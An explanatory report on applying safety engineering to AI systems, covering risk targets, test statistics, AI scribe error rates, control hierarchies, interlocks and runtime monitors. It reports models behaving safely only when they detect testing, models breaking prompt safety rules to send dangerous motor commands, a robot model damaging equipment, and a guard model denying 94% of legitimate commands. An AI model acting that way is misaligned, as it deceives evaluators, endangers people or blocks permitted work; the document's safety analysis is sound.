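Aircraft designers divide a target accident rate for the whole aircraft among its hazards. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, so the objective became fewer than one in 10 million. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each condition's share is a hundredth of that target, or one in a billion flight hours.

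A team could do the same for the car's failure to stop, again with invented figures:

1. The voice system may add 1 in 1,000,000 to a driver's yearly risk of death, which is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk.
2. The system has ten hazards that could kill. With equal shares, each may add 1 in 10,000,000.
3. The driver gives 100 stop commands a year that matter for safety. When the car does not respond, the driver fails to brake in one of 20 cases, as in the fault tree above, and one in 50 of those cases is fatal. Each missed command therefore carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.
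4. If the voice system misses a share *p* of the commands, the yearly risk is 100 × *p* × 1/1,000. This stays within 1 in 10,000,000 only if *p* is at most 1 in 1,000,000.

The fault tree assumed that technical causes spoil one stop command in 100. The team therefore has to make missed commands 10,000 times rarer.

Engineers express such requirements as safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems:

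| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and the right-hand column to those that act more often or all the time. In the car, one spoiled command in 100 means about one a year, so a backup that catches missed stop commands belongs in the middle column. It may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, the strict end of SIL 3. The team could instead spread the reduction over several layers and multiply their failure probabilities, if the layers fail independently.

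Designers could hardly claim such a level for a language model itself. HSE's guidance on control systems lets them claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system. If they claim a lower failure rate, they have to treat it as a safety-related system. IEC 61508 then prescribes methods for developing and checking software that become more demanding with each level. A company that rents a closed model cannot show that the developer followed those methods, so it has to rely heavily on tests.

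### The arithmetic of testing

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. If *p* were any higher, a run without failures would be less likely than that. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in ten, and after 3,000 it could still be one in 1,000. To show a failure rate no higher than one in a million, a team needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

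Computers can run many trials at once, but someone still has to judge the results. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026), physicians rated AI-written notes and took a median of 38 seconds to enter each rating. At that rate, entering three million ratings would take almost 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work, not counting the time to read the notes. The 31 physicians in that pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months, so at the same pace they would need 66 years to produce three million.

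### Why real tests prove less

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they match the conditions of use. Tests of language models often violate both assumptions.

Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose a team makes three million prompts by rewording 3,000 driving situations 1,000 times each. If all versions of a situation pass or fail together, the team has effectively run 3,000 trials and can claim only a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the results are partly correlated, a common approximation divides the number of trials, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the three million trials to the equivalent of about 30,000 independent ones, which supports a bound of about one in 10,000.

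Real users may also write or speak differently from the testers. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) analysed 2,075 model responses to mental health prompts. Its statistical models predicted more failures for longer prompts and for those from natural settings, but the user's background made no detectable difference in matched comparisons. A small share of requests unlike those tested can cause most of the failures. If a system fails once in a million short requests but once in 1,000 long ones, and 1% of real requests are long, its overall failure rate is about 11 times the rate measured on short requests.

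Tests sometimes leave out a whole source of error. In simulated consultations reported in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), one AI scribe carried 11 of an interpreter's 20 mistakes into the clinical note, and another carried 12. A hospital that tested a scribe only with patients who spoke the doctor's language would miss these errors.

An update to the model can restart the count, because it is hard to show that retraining did not change the relevant behaviour. If the developer of the scribe in Taylor and colleagues' pilot released a new version every six months, the physicians would produce about 22,600 notes with each version. Even if every note were perfect, that would only be enough to claim a failure rate below about one in 7,500.

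A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that red teams increasingly struggle with models that can detect and adapt to testing. More trials of the same kind do not help, because if a model behaves safely whenever it detects a test, even three million clean results do not show how it behaves when it does not detect one.

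A partial remedy is to run the model silently on live cases and send its outputs only to reviewers who will not act on them. This works for a scribe, because the model receives the same inputs as it would in use. It works less well for a controller, because the car does not carry out the model's commands, so what the model sees after its first command differs from what it would have seen in use.

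### Measured errors and harmful errors

Error rates in clinical records are far above the one-in-a-million targets that McDermid and colleagues cite. Taylor and colleagues ran their pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Physicians in several specialties volunteered to use an AI scribe and rated 356 drafts from their own consultations, usually on the same day. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real details that were misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%.

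Most of these errors would have done little damage. The physicians scored each one from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it, and only 19 notes (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5. One of these notes told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. A safety target has to address errors this serious. The scores are subjective, though, the volunteers were early adopters, and newer scribes may do better.

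How many of these errors reach the record depends on how carefully physicians edit the drafts. In the vendor's data on 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited. If serious errors were equally common in edited and unedited notes, about one note in 125 would enter the record unedited and with a serious error. The true rate of serious errors in the record could be lower, since physicians may leave notes unedited because they are good, or higher, since edited notes can still contain serious errors. If only one in 1,000 of the errors in unedited notes injured a patient, the scribe would contribute to one injury per 125,000 notes, eight times a target of one in a million.

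Error rates also depend on what researchers count. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found invented content in 1.47%. They judged 44% of those hallucinations capable of affecting diagnosis or treatment, or about one in every 155 sentences examined. If such errors are independent, a vendor could truthfully advertise a 1.47% hallucination rate for a scribe that makes at least one of these significant errors in about 18% of 30-sentence notes.

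A count of errors also gives trivial and dangerous ones equal weight. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), an AI scribe that could also see the patient's medicines got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong in simulated interviews. One error recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. Another recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies", which could kill the patient.

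Omissions are especially hard to count because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that two software tools had picked out from the same 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, with ten candidates per summary from each tool. Both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries when reviewing candidates from OmitEHR, the newer tool, but in only 12 when reviewing candidates from a language model acting as a judge. The clinicians also often disagreed. At least one confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, but both confirmed only 71.

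This disagreement affects statistical guarantees too. *CARE* (2026) describes software that flags likely errors in medical summaries. Its thresholds are set on labelled examples to keep undetected errors below a chosen limit. On short consultation notes, the software's score for undetected omissions was 3.3% using the reference labels, 6.7% using one clinician's labels and 21.0% using another's. The figures are rough because they come from 15 or 16 documents, but they show that such a guarantee covers only what is labelled as an error.

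### Estimating probabilities without enough data

If tests cannot establish a rate of one in a million, a team can try to estimate it from other evidence. In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear and aerospace engineers list the possible accidents, multiply the frequency of each by its consequences and add up the results. For rare accidents, they use fault trees to work out the frequency from records of more common events, such as pump failures.

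Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to general-purpose AI. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that trace the steps from the system to a harm. They then assign each scenario one of six severity levels and a broad likelihood band, and record their evidence and assumptions. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and lean towards the highest reasonable estimate. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

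The method was designed for risks to society as a whole, so it favours breadth over detail. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Its bands would also suit a single application. A car maker that doesn't know how often drivers fail to brake could write "between one in 100 and one in ten" and show how that range affects the result.

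The strongest objection is that the bands may be too wide to show whether a risk is acceptable. If a scenario has four steps and the assessors know each probability only to within a factor of ten, the product can range over a factor of 10,000. HSE's limits for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk to the public are only a factor of 100 apart, so the same hazard could fall in any of the three regions. Discussion may narrow the differences between the assessors' estimates without making them more accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can break a neural network into components with known failure rates, so assessors can't calculate a model's failure rate from its parts, as engineers do for a power grid. The method can't show that a system meets a target of one in a million, but it can still help a team rank its hazards and find the step for which it most needs data.

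### Doing without failure probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that probabilistic assessment is impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes and attackers adapt to the defences. They propose more than 100 strategies that need no probabilities, drawn from engineering, medicine and other fields. One is to add a safety margin, as when engineers make a lift stronger than its expected load requires so that an unexpected load is unlikely to break it. Another is fail-safe design, where a system enters a safe state when something unusual happens. A third is bounding analysis, where designers assume the worst a component could do and make sure the result would be tolerable.

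Even aviation regulators, who set one-in-a-billion targets, sometimes take this approach. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US regulator, explains that single brake failures can happen in too many different circumstances to estimate their frequency. The rules instead require that no single failure in the brake system more than doubles the stopping distance. A hospital could similarly limit the drug in a pump's syringe to an amount that cannot endanger the patient. No infusion rate that a model sent to the pump could then cause a fatal overdose from that syringe, however often the model was wrong.

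Gutfraind and Bier also report a trial of their catalogue on a system that answered questions from a knowledge base and sometimes hallucinated. The reviewers judged 15% of its strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the project had already considered or adopted another 31%. These percentages don't measure how much the strategies reduce hallucination.

The main weakness of such strategies is that most give a team no way to tell when it has done enough. A safety margin requires a known strength, which nobody can measure for a language model. Adding safeguards as a precaution can backfire because overlapping safety systems can create new ways to fail, as Gutfraind and Bier note of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. They expect teams to move towards using probabilities as data accumulate.

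A worst-case limit provides a stopping point only where designers can make the worst case tolerable. A car that cannot exceed walking pace is of little use on a motorway, and no physical limit stops a scribe from leaving out an allergy. Where a limit is possible, it also makes testing more practical. If a speed limit in car parks meant that the car could cause nothing worse than bruises there, one such accident in 1,000 journeys would be acceptable under the matrix at the start of this section. The team could then use 3,000 independent trials, instead of three million, to show that the car was safe enough.

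## The order in which controls are preferred

Safety engineers look for some kinds of control before others because some depend on fewer things going right. They call the sequence an order of precedence, or a hierarchy of controls. For example, a speed limit built into a car protects people in a car park even if the model, the microphone and the driver all fail, while a warning on the dashboard protects them only if the driver notices it and reacts in time.

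### Four established orders

The shortest order, from the ISO/IEC guide, has three steps. Designers start with inherently safe design, which means eliminating hazards or reducing risks by changing the product's design or how it operates. They then add guards and protective devices, and finally provide information for users.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* ranks controls in five steps. An older edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, had four and began with "design for minimum risk". The newer edition separates removing a hazard from reducing its risk. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the standard also covers AI and autonomous systems.

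The US CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* explains the five levels of controls that its National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) uses for workplaces. The European Union's AI Act also sets an order of preference for controls on the systems it classes as high-risk, but those rules take effect only in 2027 or 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

| What the control does | ISO/IEC | Department of Defense | CDC | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
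|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the hazard | Inherently safe design | Eliminate hazards through design selection | Elimination | (a) Elimination or reduction through design and development |
| Makes the design less dangerous | Inherently safe design | Reduce risk through design alteration | Substitution | (a), as above |
| Blocks or interrupts the harm | Guards and protective devices | Engineered features or devices | Engineering controls | (b) Mitigation and control measures |
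| Alerts people to danger | No separate step | Warning devices | No separate step | No separate step |
| Relies on what people know and do | Information for end users | Signage, procedures, training and protective equipment | Administrative controls, then personal protective equipment | (c) Information and, where appropriate, training |

The wording of Article 9(5) matters because it will bind companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. It begins with the required result: the residual risk of each hazard, and "the overall residual risk" of the system, must be "judged to be acceptable". The company must then ensure three things:

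- (a) It eliminates or reduces the risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development".
- (b) Where appropriate, it adds "adequate mitigation and control measures addressing risks that cannot be eliminated".
- (c) It provides the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, trains the organisations that will use the system.

Article 9(5) does not explicitly rank the items in this list, but the second applies only to risks that remain after design, so design comes first. Elimination and reduction share one item, so a company that could remove a hazard altogether might argue that it may reduce the risk instead. The military standard avoids this problem by making elimination a separate step.

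### The argument behind the orders

CDC ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls highest because they work "without significant human interaction". The reason in the ISO/IEC guide is similar. Safety that is part of the product tends to last, whereas even good guards can fail, people can get round them, and users may ignore information. The argument behind both runs as follows:

1. A control prevents harm only if it works at the moment of danger.
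2. To work at that moment, it may need other things to go right. A sensor has to detect the obstacle, for example, or a driver has to hear an alarm and brake.
3. Each of these things can go wrong.
4. Other things being equal, a control that needs less to go right at the moment of danger will fail less often.
5. Removing a hazard needs nothing to go right at that moment. A protective device needs its parts to work. A warning needs working parts and an attentive person, and a written procedure needs someone to remember it without a prompt.

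If an obstacle sensor works 99 times in 100 and drivers respond to its alarm nine times in ten, the alarm prevents about 89% of collisions. Connecting the same sensor directly to reliable brakes prevents 99%.

The argument's weak point is the assumption of "other things being equal". It is based on the number of things that have to go right, not on how dependable each one is, and a trained person with plenty of time may be more dependable than a cheap sensor. People also cope with situations that no designer foresaw, so replacing them can remove protection as well as error. The argument supports a default order but does not prove that every device is better than every person.

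The older orders treat people as the main source of unreliability because conventional machines mostly do what their designers specified. A language model adds another source. It is unclear where training a model to make fewer mistakes belongs in the table, because this changes the design of the product, as the strongest controls do, but still depends on correct behaviour at the moment of danger, as the weakest do.

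### A ranking for general-purpose AI

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 proposed AI controls from 13 frameworks into four categories, including governance and technical security. Four of the frameworks did not link their controls to particular risks. The categories help people find a control and agree on what to call it, but they are not ranked in order of preference, so a hospital worried about wrong doses could not use them to decide what to try first.

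Safety engineers at the University of York have proposed a ranking with five kinds of control, from most to least preferred:

1. An extrinsic engineered control that conventional methods can assure, meaning that engineers can show by analysis and testing that it works. An example is software that blocks a lane change unless the car's sensors show a clear lane.
2. An extrinsic control that itself uses AI, provided that engineers can assure it. A small vision model trained only to detect pedestrians might qualify.
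3. Control by a person who has enough time to act, such as a pharmacist who checks a drafted prescription before anyone dispenses the drug.
4. An intrinsic control, such as retraining a model so that it no longer refuses the command to stop.
5. A hybrid measure. In retrieval, for instance, software finds passages in trusted documents and adds them to the model's prompt.

The ranking fits the argument above if the model is treated as one of the things that can go wrong. A lane-change block works even if the model chooses the wrong command, whereas retraining still relies on the model to avoid its own errors. Engineers must also be able to assure any AI used in an extrinsic control, so a second large language model that checks the first does not rank high merely because it is separate from the first.

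Hybrid measures are harder to rank as a group, so a team would do better to split each one into its parts and rank each part by what it relies on. Retrieval, for example, needs the search to find the right passage and the model to use it correctly, which is a reason to rank it last. But the software could also show the nurse the passage word for word next to the model's answer, and that part of the measure does not depend on the model.

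### Removing the model or narrowing its task

The York ranking leaves out eliminating the hazard, the step that the older orders put first. Safety+Health, a workplace safety magazine, gives the example of a worker who gets hurt while taking a sample. The investigators look into training, protective equipment and the sampling station, but nobody asks whether the worker needed to take the sample at all. A team that used only the York ranking could similarly fail to ask whether it needs to use the model, because all five ranks apply to a model that is already in use.

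The York engineers ranked controls on a model, and the decision to use one arguably comes earlier. In practice, a manager may sign the contract before any safety engineer is involved. CDC notes that elimination and substitution are hard to introduce into an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest options at the design stage. Both should therefore rank ahead of the five York controls and be considered before anyone chooses a model.

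Elimination in these orders means removing the hazard, not necessarily the AI. Medical records contained wrong allergies long before AI scribes were introduced. A hospital that stopped using its scribe would remove the model's errors but return to those of tired doctors, and nobody yet knows which are worse. The hospital has to compare the two before claiming that giving up the scribe reduces the risk.

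Substitution requires a similar comparison. A hospital could let the scribe draft most of the note but copy the list of medicines directly from its prescribing system. The model could no longer turn 1 mg into 10 mg in that list. However, the prescribing system may not include tablets the patient buys without a prescription, which the scribe could have picked up when the patient mentioned them to the doctor. CDC advises employers to weigh such new risks against the original ones, and the ISO/IEC guide warns in general against reducing one risk in a way that makes another intolerable.

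Narrowing a model's task is often more realistic than doing without it. The Department of Defense has a scheme that makes the benefit visible. Because past data cannot show how often a single software function will fail, the standard grades software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has. The grades for accidents that could kill include these:

| Role of the software | Required work | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
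|---|---|---|
| Acts on its own, with no chance for anyone to step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing | High |
| Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, and in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| Informs an operator's decisions, and nobody has to act to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing | Medium |

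A company that rents a closed model cannot analyse the model's code. If the company lets the model act alone, it must record a high risk, but if it gives the model a narrower role, it may be able to do all the required work. A company can easily claim the advisory grade when that grade does not apply. For example, an AI scribe only produces text, but it does not meet the condition in the last row if a doctor must spot a wrong allergy in that text to avoid a fatal prescription.

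### A person or a better model

The York engineers themselves call the relative order of human and intrinsic controls debatable. A pharmacist has knowledge that does not come from the model, so they may catch errors that the model cannot. Retraining, an intrinsic control, affects every output at any hour, whereas a person's attention fades. But the next model update may undo its effect.

Suppose 1,000 notes contain 40 wrong doses. Retraining the model to halve the error rate leaves 20. A pharmacist who catches 80% of the original errors leaves eight, but a rushed one who catches 30% leaves 28. The pharmacist's check is better than retraining only if it catches more than half of the errors.

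The phrase "enough time" in the York ranking therefore matters more than the order of the two controls. A pharmacist who can look up the patient's history before releasing the drug has enough time, but a driver with two seconds to notice a wrong command and brake does not, so a better model would help more in the driver's case. A team can also use both controls. If retraining cuts the original 40 wrong doses to 20 and the pharmacist still catches 80% of them, four remain.

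### Starting from the data or from the outside

Another recent order seems to reverse the York ranking, which puts changes to the model near the bottom. Ziosi and colleagues, who write about the most capable general-purpose models, start with measures that act on the training data, followed by the model, the system around it and finally the wider ecosystem, where measures include documentation and incident reports. They base this order on the ISO/IEC guide and liken filtering the training data to inherently safe design.

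Much of the disagreement reflects the difference between upstream and downstream safety. For Ziosi and colleagues, a typical danger is that a model contains knowledge that would help with a biological attack. If the model never learns it, nobody can misuse that knowledge in any application. The York engineers start from one application, where the hazard might be a wrong infusion rate. A developer cannot filter drug doses out of a model that has to write about them, so the inherently safe design is to limit the amount of drug in the syringe. Ziosi and colleagues consider a control stronger if it is closer to the source of the risk, while the York engineers consider it stronger if it is easier to assure.

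Ziosi and colleagues also doubt whether measures near the source work well enough to be preferred. Early evidence suggests that filtering training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but can't prevent simpler tendencies such as toxicity. "Unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove a dangerous ability after training, suppress it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. In one public competition, people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

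They are not much more confident about system-level measures. Monitoring mainly detects problems, and techniques that steer a model while it runs remain brittle. But most of their system-level examples are AI classifiers and steering methods, which give little reason to doubt a conventional block on lane changes.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. They suggest that AI developers likewise make models safer by changing how they train them, for example to limit what the models can contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

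The two approaches still conflict where either could deal with the same hazard. For example, a voice-controlled car might change lanes when the transcript is empty. The developer could train the model not to do this, or a programmer could add a line of code that sends no command when there is no text. An order that starts with the data and the model puts training first, but the line of code is clearly better because engineers can check it completely and it will still work when the developer releases a new model.

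For a public chatbot that answers questions about chemistry, nobody can write a rule that blocks dangerous requests, because they have no fixed form. Keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model is then the better control, if it stays out. The choice depends on whether someone can specify the dangerous output in advance, which is usually easier for a machine's commands than for free text.

### Rank and measured effectiveness

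The Department of Defense says its five steps are "in order of decreasing effectiveness". CDC more cautiously bases its order on "general effectiveness" and adds that the lowest two levels can also work. This caution is justified because the order ranks kinds of controls, and effectiveness depends on the particular control and where it is used.

A control's effectiveness depends on the share of dangerous cases it covers and how often it works in those cases. The ranks mostly concern the second factor. Suppose a hospital installs software that never fails to block a dose above the drug's maximum. If only 10% of wrong doses exceed the maximum, the software stops 10% of them. A pharmacist who checks every dose and catches 70% of the errors stops seven times as many.

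A badly built control can protect even less than its coverage suggests. If the software applies adult limits on a children's ward, it will let through doses that could kill a child, and staff may check less carefully because they trust it. People also look for ways round blocks that get in the way of their work. CDC says the best engineering controls need little action from users, prevent users from interfering with them and don't make the job harder.

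Measurements can therefore justify departing from the ranking, but they go out of date. Suppose testers plant 300 wrong doses and the pharmacist finds 270. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is roughly 86% to 93%, but only under the test conditions. It is weak evidence about the rate on a night shift, or with a new model whose errors look more plausible. The software limit, by contrast, will reject the same doses next year as today unless someone changes it.

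Ranking controls helps a team decide what to try first and how often a control will need fresh evidence, but the team should use measurements to decide how much risk reduction to claim for it. The Department of Defense requires teams to validate the effectiveness of every measure they select. Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. If the pharmacist is more effective than the software, the hospital should credit the pharmacist with more risk reduction and improve the software, but it has no reason to switch the software off.

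### When to move down a rank

The established orders differ on when a weaker control is allowed. The ISO/IEC guide allows one when safe design cannot "reasonably" remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. The Department of Defense allows one when the stronger measure is not feasible, and tells teams to reduce risk within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. The AI Act refers to what is "technically feasible" and does not mention cost, so it is the strictest of the three as written.

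All three conditions are open to abuse. A company that has already built its product around a model can easily conclude that every alternative is unfeasible. A stricter rule for an AI application would be:

1. Before choosing any control, list the candidates at every rank, beginning with elimination, substitution and a narrower task.
2. Start at the top. Reject a candidate only if it is technically impossible, creates at least as much risk as it removes, sacrifices a benefit that outweighs the risk and that people cannot get more safely, or costs grossly more than the risk reduction is worth.
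3. Adopt the remaining candidates at that rank, and estimate the residual risk from evidence about those particular controls.
4. Move down a rank if the residual risk is still above the target. If it is not, still add any weaker control whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.
5. Never rely only on instructions, training or protective equipment for a hazard that could kill or permanently disable someone.

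The Department of Defense says teams should avoid relying on training and warnings alone for its two most severe categories of accident. It also forbids them to count a hazard as eliminated because of such measures, however many they provide.

The team needs a written record so that others can check its decisions. The Department of Defense requires a log of each hazard and the accidents it could cause, the initial and target risk, the measures considered and the measures selected. The log must also show the hazard's current status, the evidence that the risk has fallen, and the formal acceptance of the remaining risk. This minimum does not include the reasons for rejecting a stronger control. For an AI application, the team should add those reasons and the version of the model it tested, since the reasons may not hold for a new version.

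The record for the voice-controlled car that fails to stop might include these decisions:

| Kind of control | Candidate | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove "stop" from the spoken commands | Reject. Drivers who control the car by voice will say it anyway. |
| Substitution | Let a simple keyword detector trigger the stop script without the language model | Adopt. It cannot refuse, but it could react to the radio or to "don't stop", so unnecessary stops need their own analysis. |
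| Extrinsic engineered control | Brake automatically when radar detects an obstacle | Adopt. It does not depend on speech. |
| Human control | Sound a chime when the car has not understood a command | Adopt, but claim no risk reduction without a test. |
| Intrinsic control | Retrain the model not to refuse stop commands | Reject. The company rents a closed model, and the keyword detector bypasses it. |

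The first decision relies on the ISO/IEC guide's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. Deleting the command from the manual would leave the hazard in place, because a frightened driver will still shout "stop".

The team can calculate how far down the order it has to go. In the earlier example, technical causes made one stop command in 100 fail, and the target was one in a million. Suppose the keyword detector reduces this to one in 1,000 and automatic braking handles 99 in 100 of the remaining cases. If the two fail independently, one command in 100,000 still goes unanswered, which is ten times the target rate.

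The chime would close the gap only if it cut the share of drivers who fail to brake from one in 20 to one in 200. But it sounds only after the car has failed to obey, when the driver may have little time left. Unless a realistic test shows a reduction that large, the team should return to a control higher in the order and narrow the task, for example by allowing voice control only at walking pace in car parks.

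## Engineered controls outside the model

In the voice-controlled car, the lane-change block and the automatic brakes both protect people by using a simple component that engineers fully understand to limit what a complex one can do. A command limit rejects any value outside a fixed range, such as an infusion rate above a drug's maximum. An interlock allows a command only when the machine is in a suitable state. For example, a microwave oven heats only when its door is shut. A monitor with a fallback tracks the machine's state and switches to a simpler controller when danger approaches.

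### Limits on commands

Developers can enforce a limit in software or write it into the model's prompt. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, compared the two at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where the APEXA system lets language models analyse X-ray data and move the motors that position the equipment. They tried to make four models send dangerous motor commands, using 50 scenarios for each model. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command, usually a very long move or a position out of range. No trial did when software checked position, limit switches, length of move, speed and duration before any command went out.

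The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the software blocked what the test counted as dangerous and the motors were simulated. The 15 failures are more informative because they show that models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes break safety rules in their own prompts.

Limits on a robot's range of movement cannot by themselves prevent accidents that depend on its surroundings. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose where a pair of robot arms should move. In simulation, software rejected positions that were out of range or that the arms could not reach, but Astra still knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next block. The researchers stopped their tests on real arms after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands. Some of these commands damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt.

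### What an interlock has to know

An interlock must check the state of the machine as well as the command. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of a factory operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window. The machine has a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone reaching in. The command is safe if the curtain is clear, but it could injure someone if a beam is blocked.

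A check that sees only the text cannot get both cases right:

1. It receives the same words in both cases.
2. If it always gives the same answer to the same words, it is right in one case and wrong in the other.
3. If it answers at random and allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* when the curtain is clear and 1 − *q* when it is not. On average it gets *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 of the two cases right.

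Taukoor and colleagues then tested four language models on 15 pairs of cases. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and a model scored only if it answered both correctly.

| Model | Command only | Command and safety rules | Command, rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
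| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Without the machine state, both prompts in a pair were identical, so the three successes were luck. Including the state made a correct answer possible, but Llama 3.1 8B still denied 94% of the commands and would have blocked most of the factory's legitimate work.

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this problem. When it saw only the text, Mistral Small denied every command in the 50 test cases and was right 33 times. Mistral 7B allowed every command and was right 17 times. Neither model could tell safe cases from unsafe ones, and Mistral Small scored higher only because the test contained more unsafe cases.

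The scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would make such mistakes. The models were small and open, the researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and no command reached a machine. The machine states were also complete and up to date, which real sensor data may not be. But the proof applies to any model, however capable, including guard models, which check another model's inputs or outputs, if they see only text. One guard model, Llama Guard 3, flagged none of the 28 commands in a group where safety depended on the machine's state.

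Once the rules and the state are available, a short program can apply them, so there is little reason to use a language model. In the study, such a program got all 15 pairs right, although it used the same rules that defined the correct answers. The program also has to run at the last moment, and the interlock must keep checking while the machine runs, because the approval is out of date if someone reaches through the light curtain a second after the check.

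### A monitor and a fallback

A series of commands can be dangerous even if each one looks acceptable. Engineers address this with the Simplex architecture, which monitors the machine itself. *GURU* (2026) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha and describes its later use in aircraft and spacecraft under the name "runtime assurance".

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes the architecture's three parts: a high-performance controller that does not have to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it does not have to do the AI's job.

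The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still recover. The safety engineers at York give the example of a drone that could stall, which happens when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle, known as the angle of attack. The monitor calculates how close the drone is to a stall from its speed and angle of attack, and allows for errors in the measurements. With invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

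- The wing stalls at 15°. The sensor may read 1.5° too low, and the angle can rise by another 2° in the half second that the fallback needs to lower the nose. The monitor therefore has to take over at a reading of 15 − 1.5 − 2 = 11.5°.
- In level flight the drone stalls below 15 metres a second. The speed sensor may read 1 m/s too high, and the drone can lose another 1 m/s in that half second. The monitor has to take over at a reading of 17 m/s.

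The minimum speed limit has to change with the manoeuvre. In a level turn with the wings banked at 60°, the wing must produce twice as much lift as in straight and level flight, so the stall speed rises by a factor of √2 to about 21 m/s. A monitor that still used the limit for straight and level flight would act too late.

These calculations don't depend on how the AI works, and they can be fast. In Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer's *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a mobile robot's monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

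Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If the drone's monitor returned control as soon as the angle fell below 11.5°, the AI might raise the nose again at once. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. A gap between the two thresholds helps. For example, the monitor could take control at 11.5° and return it at 8°.

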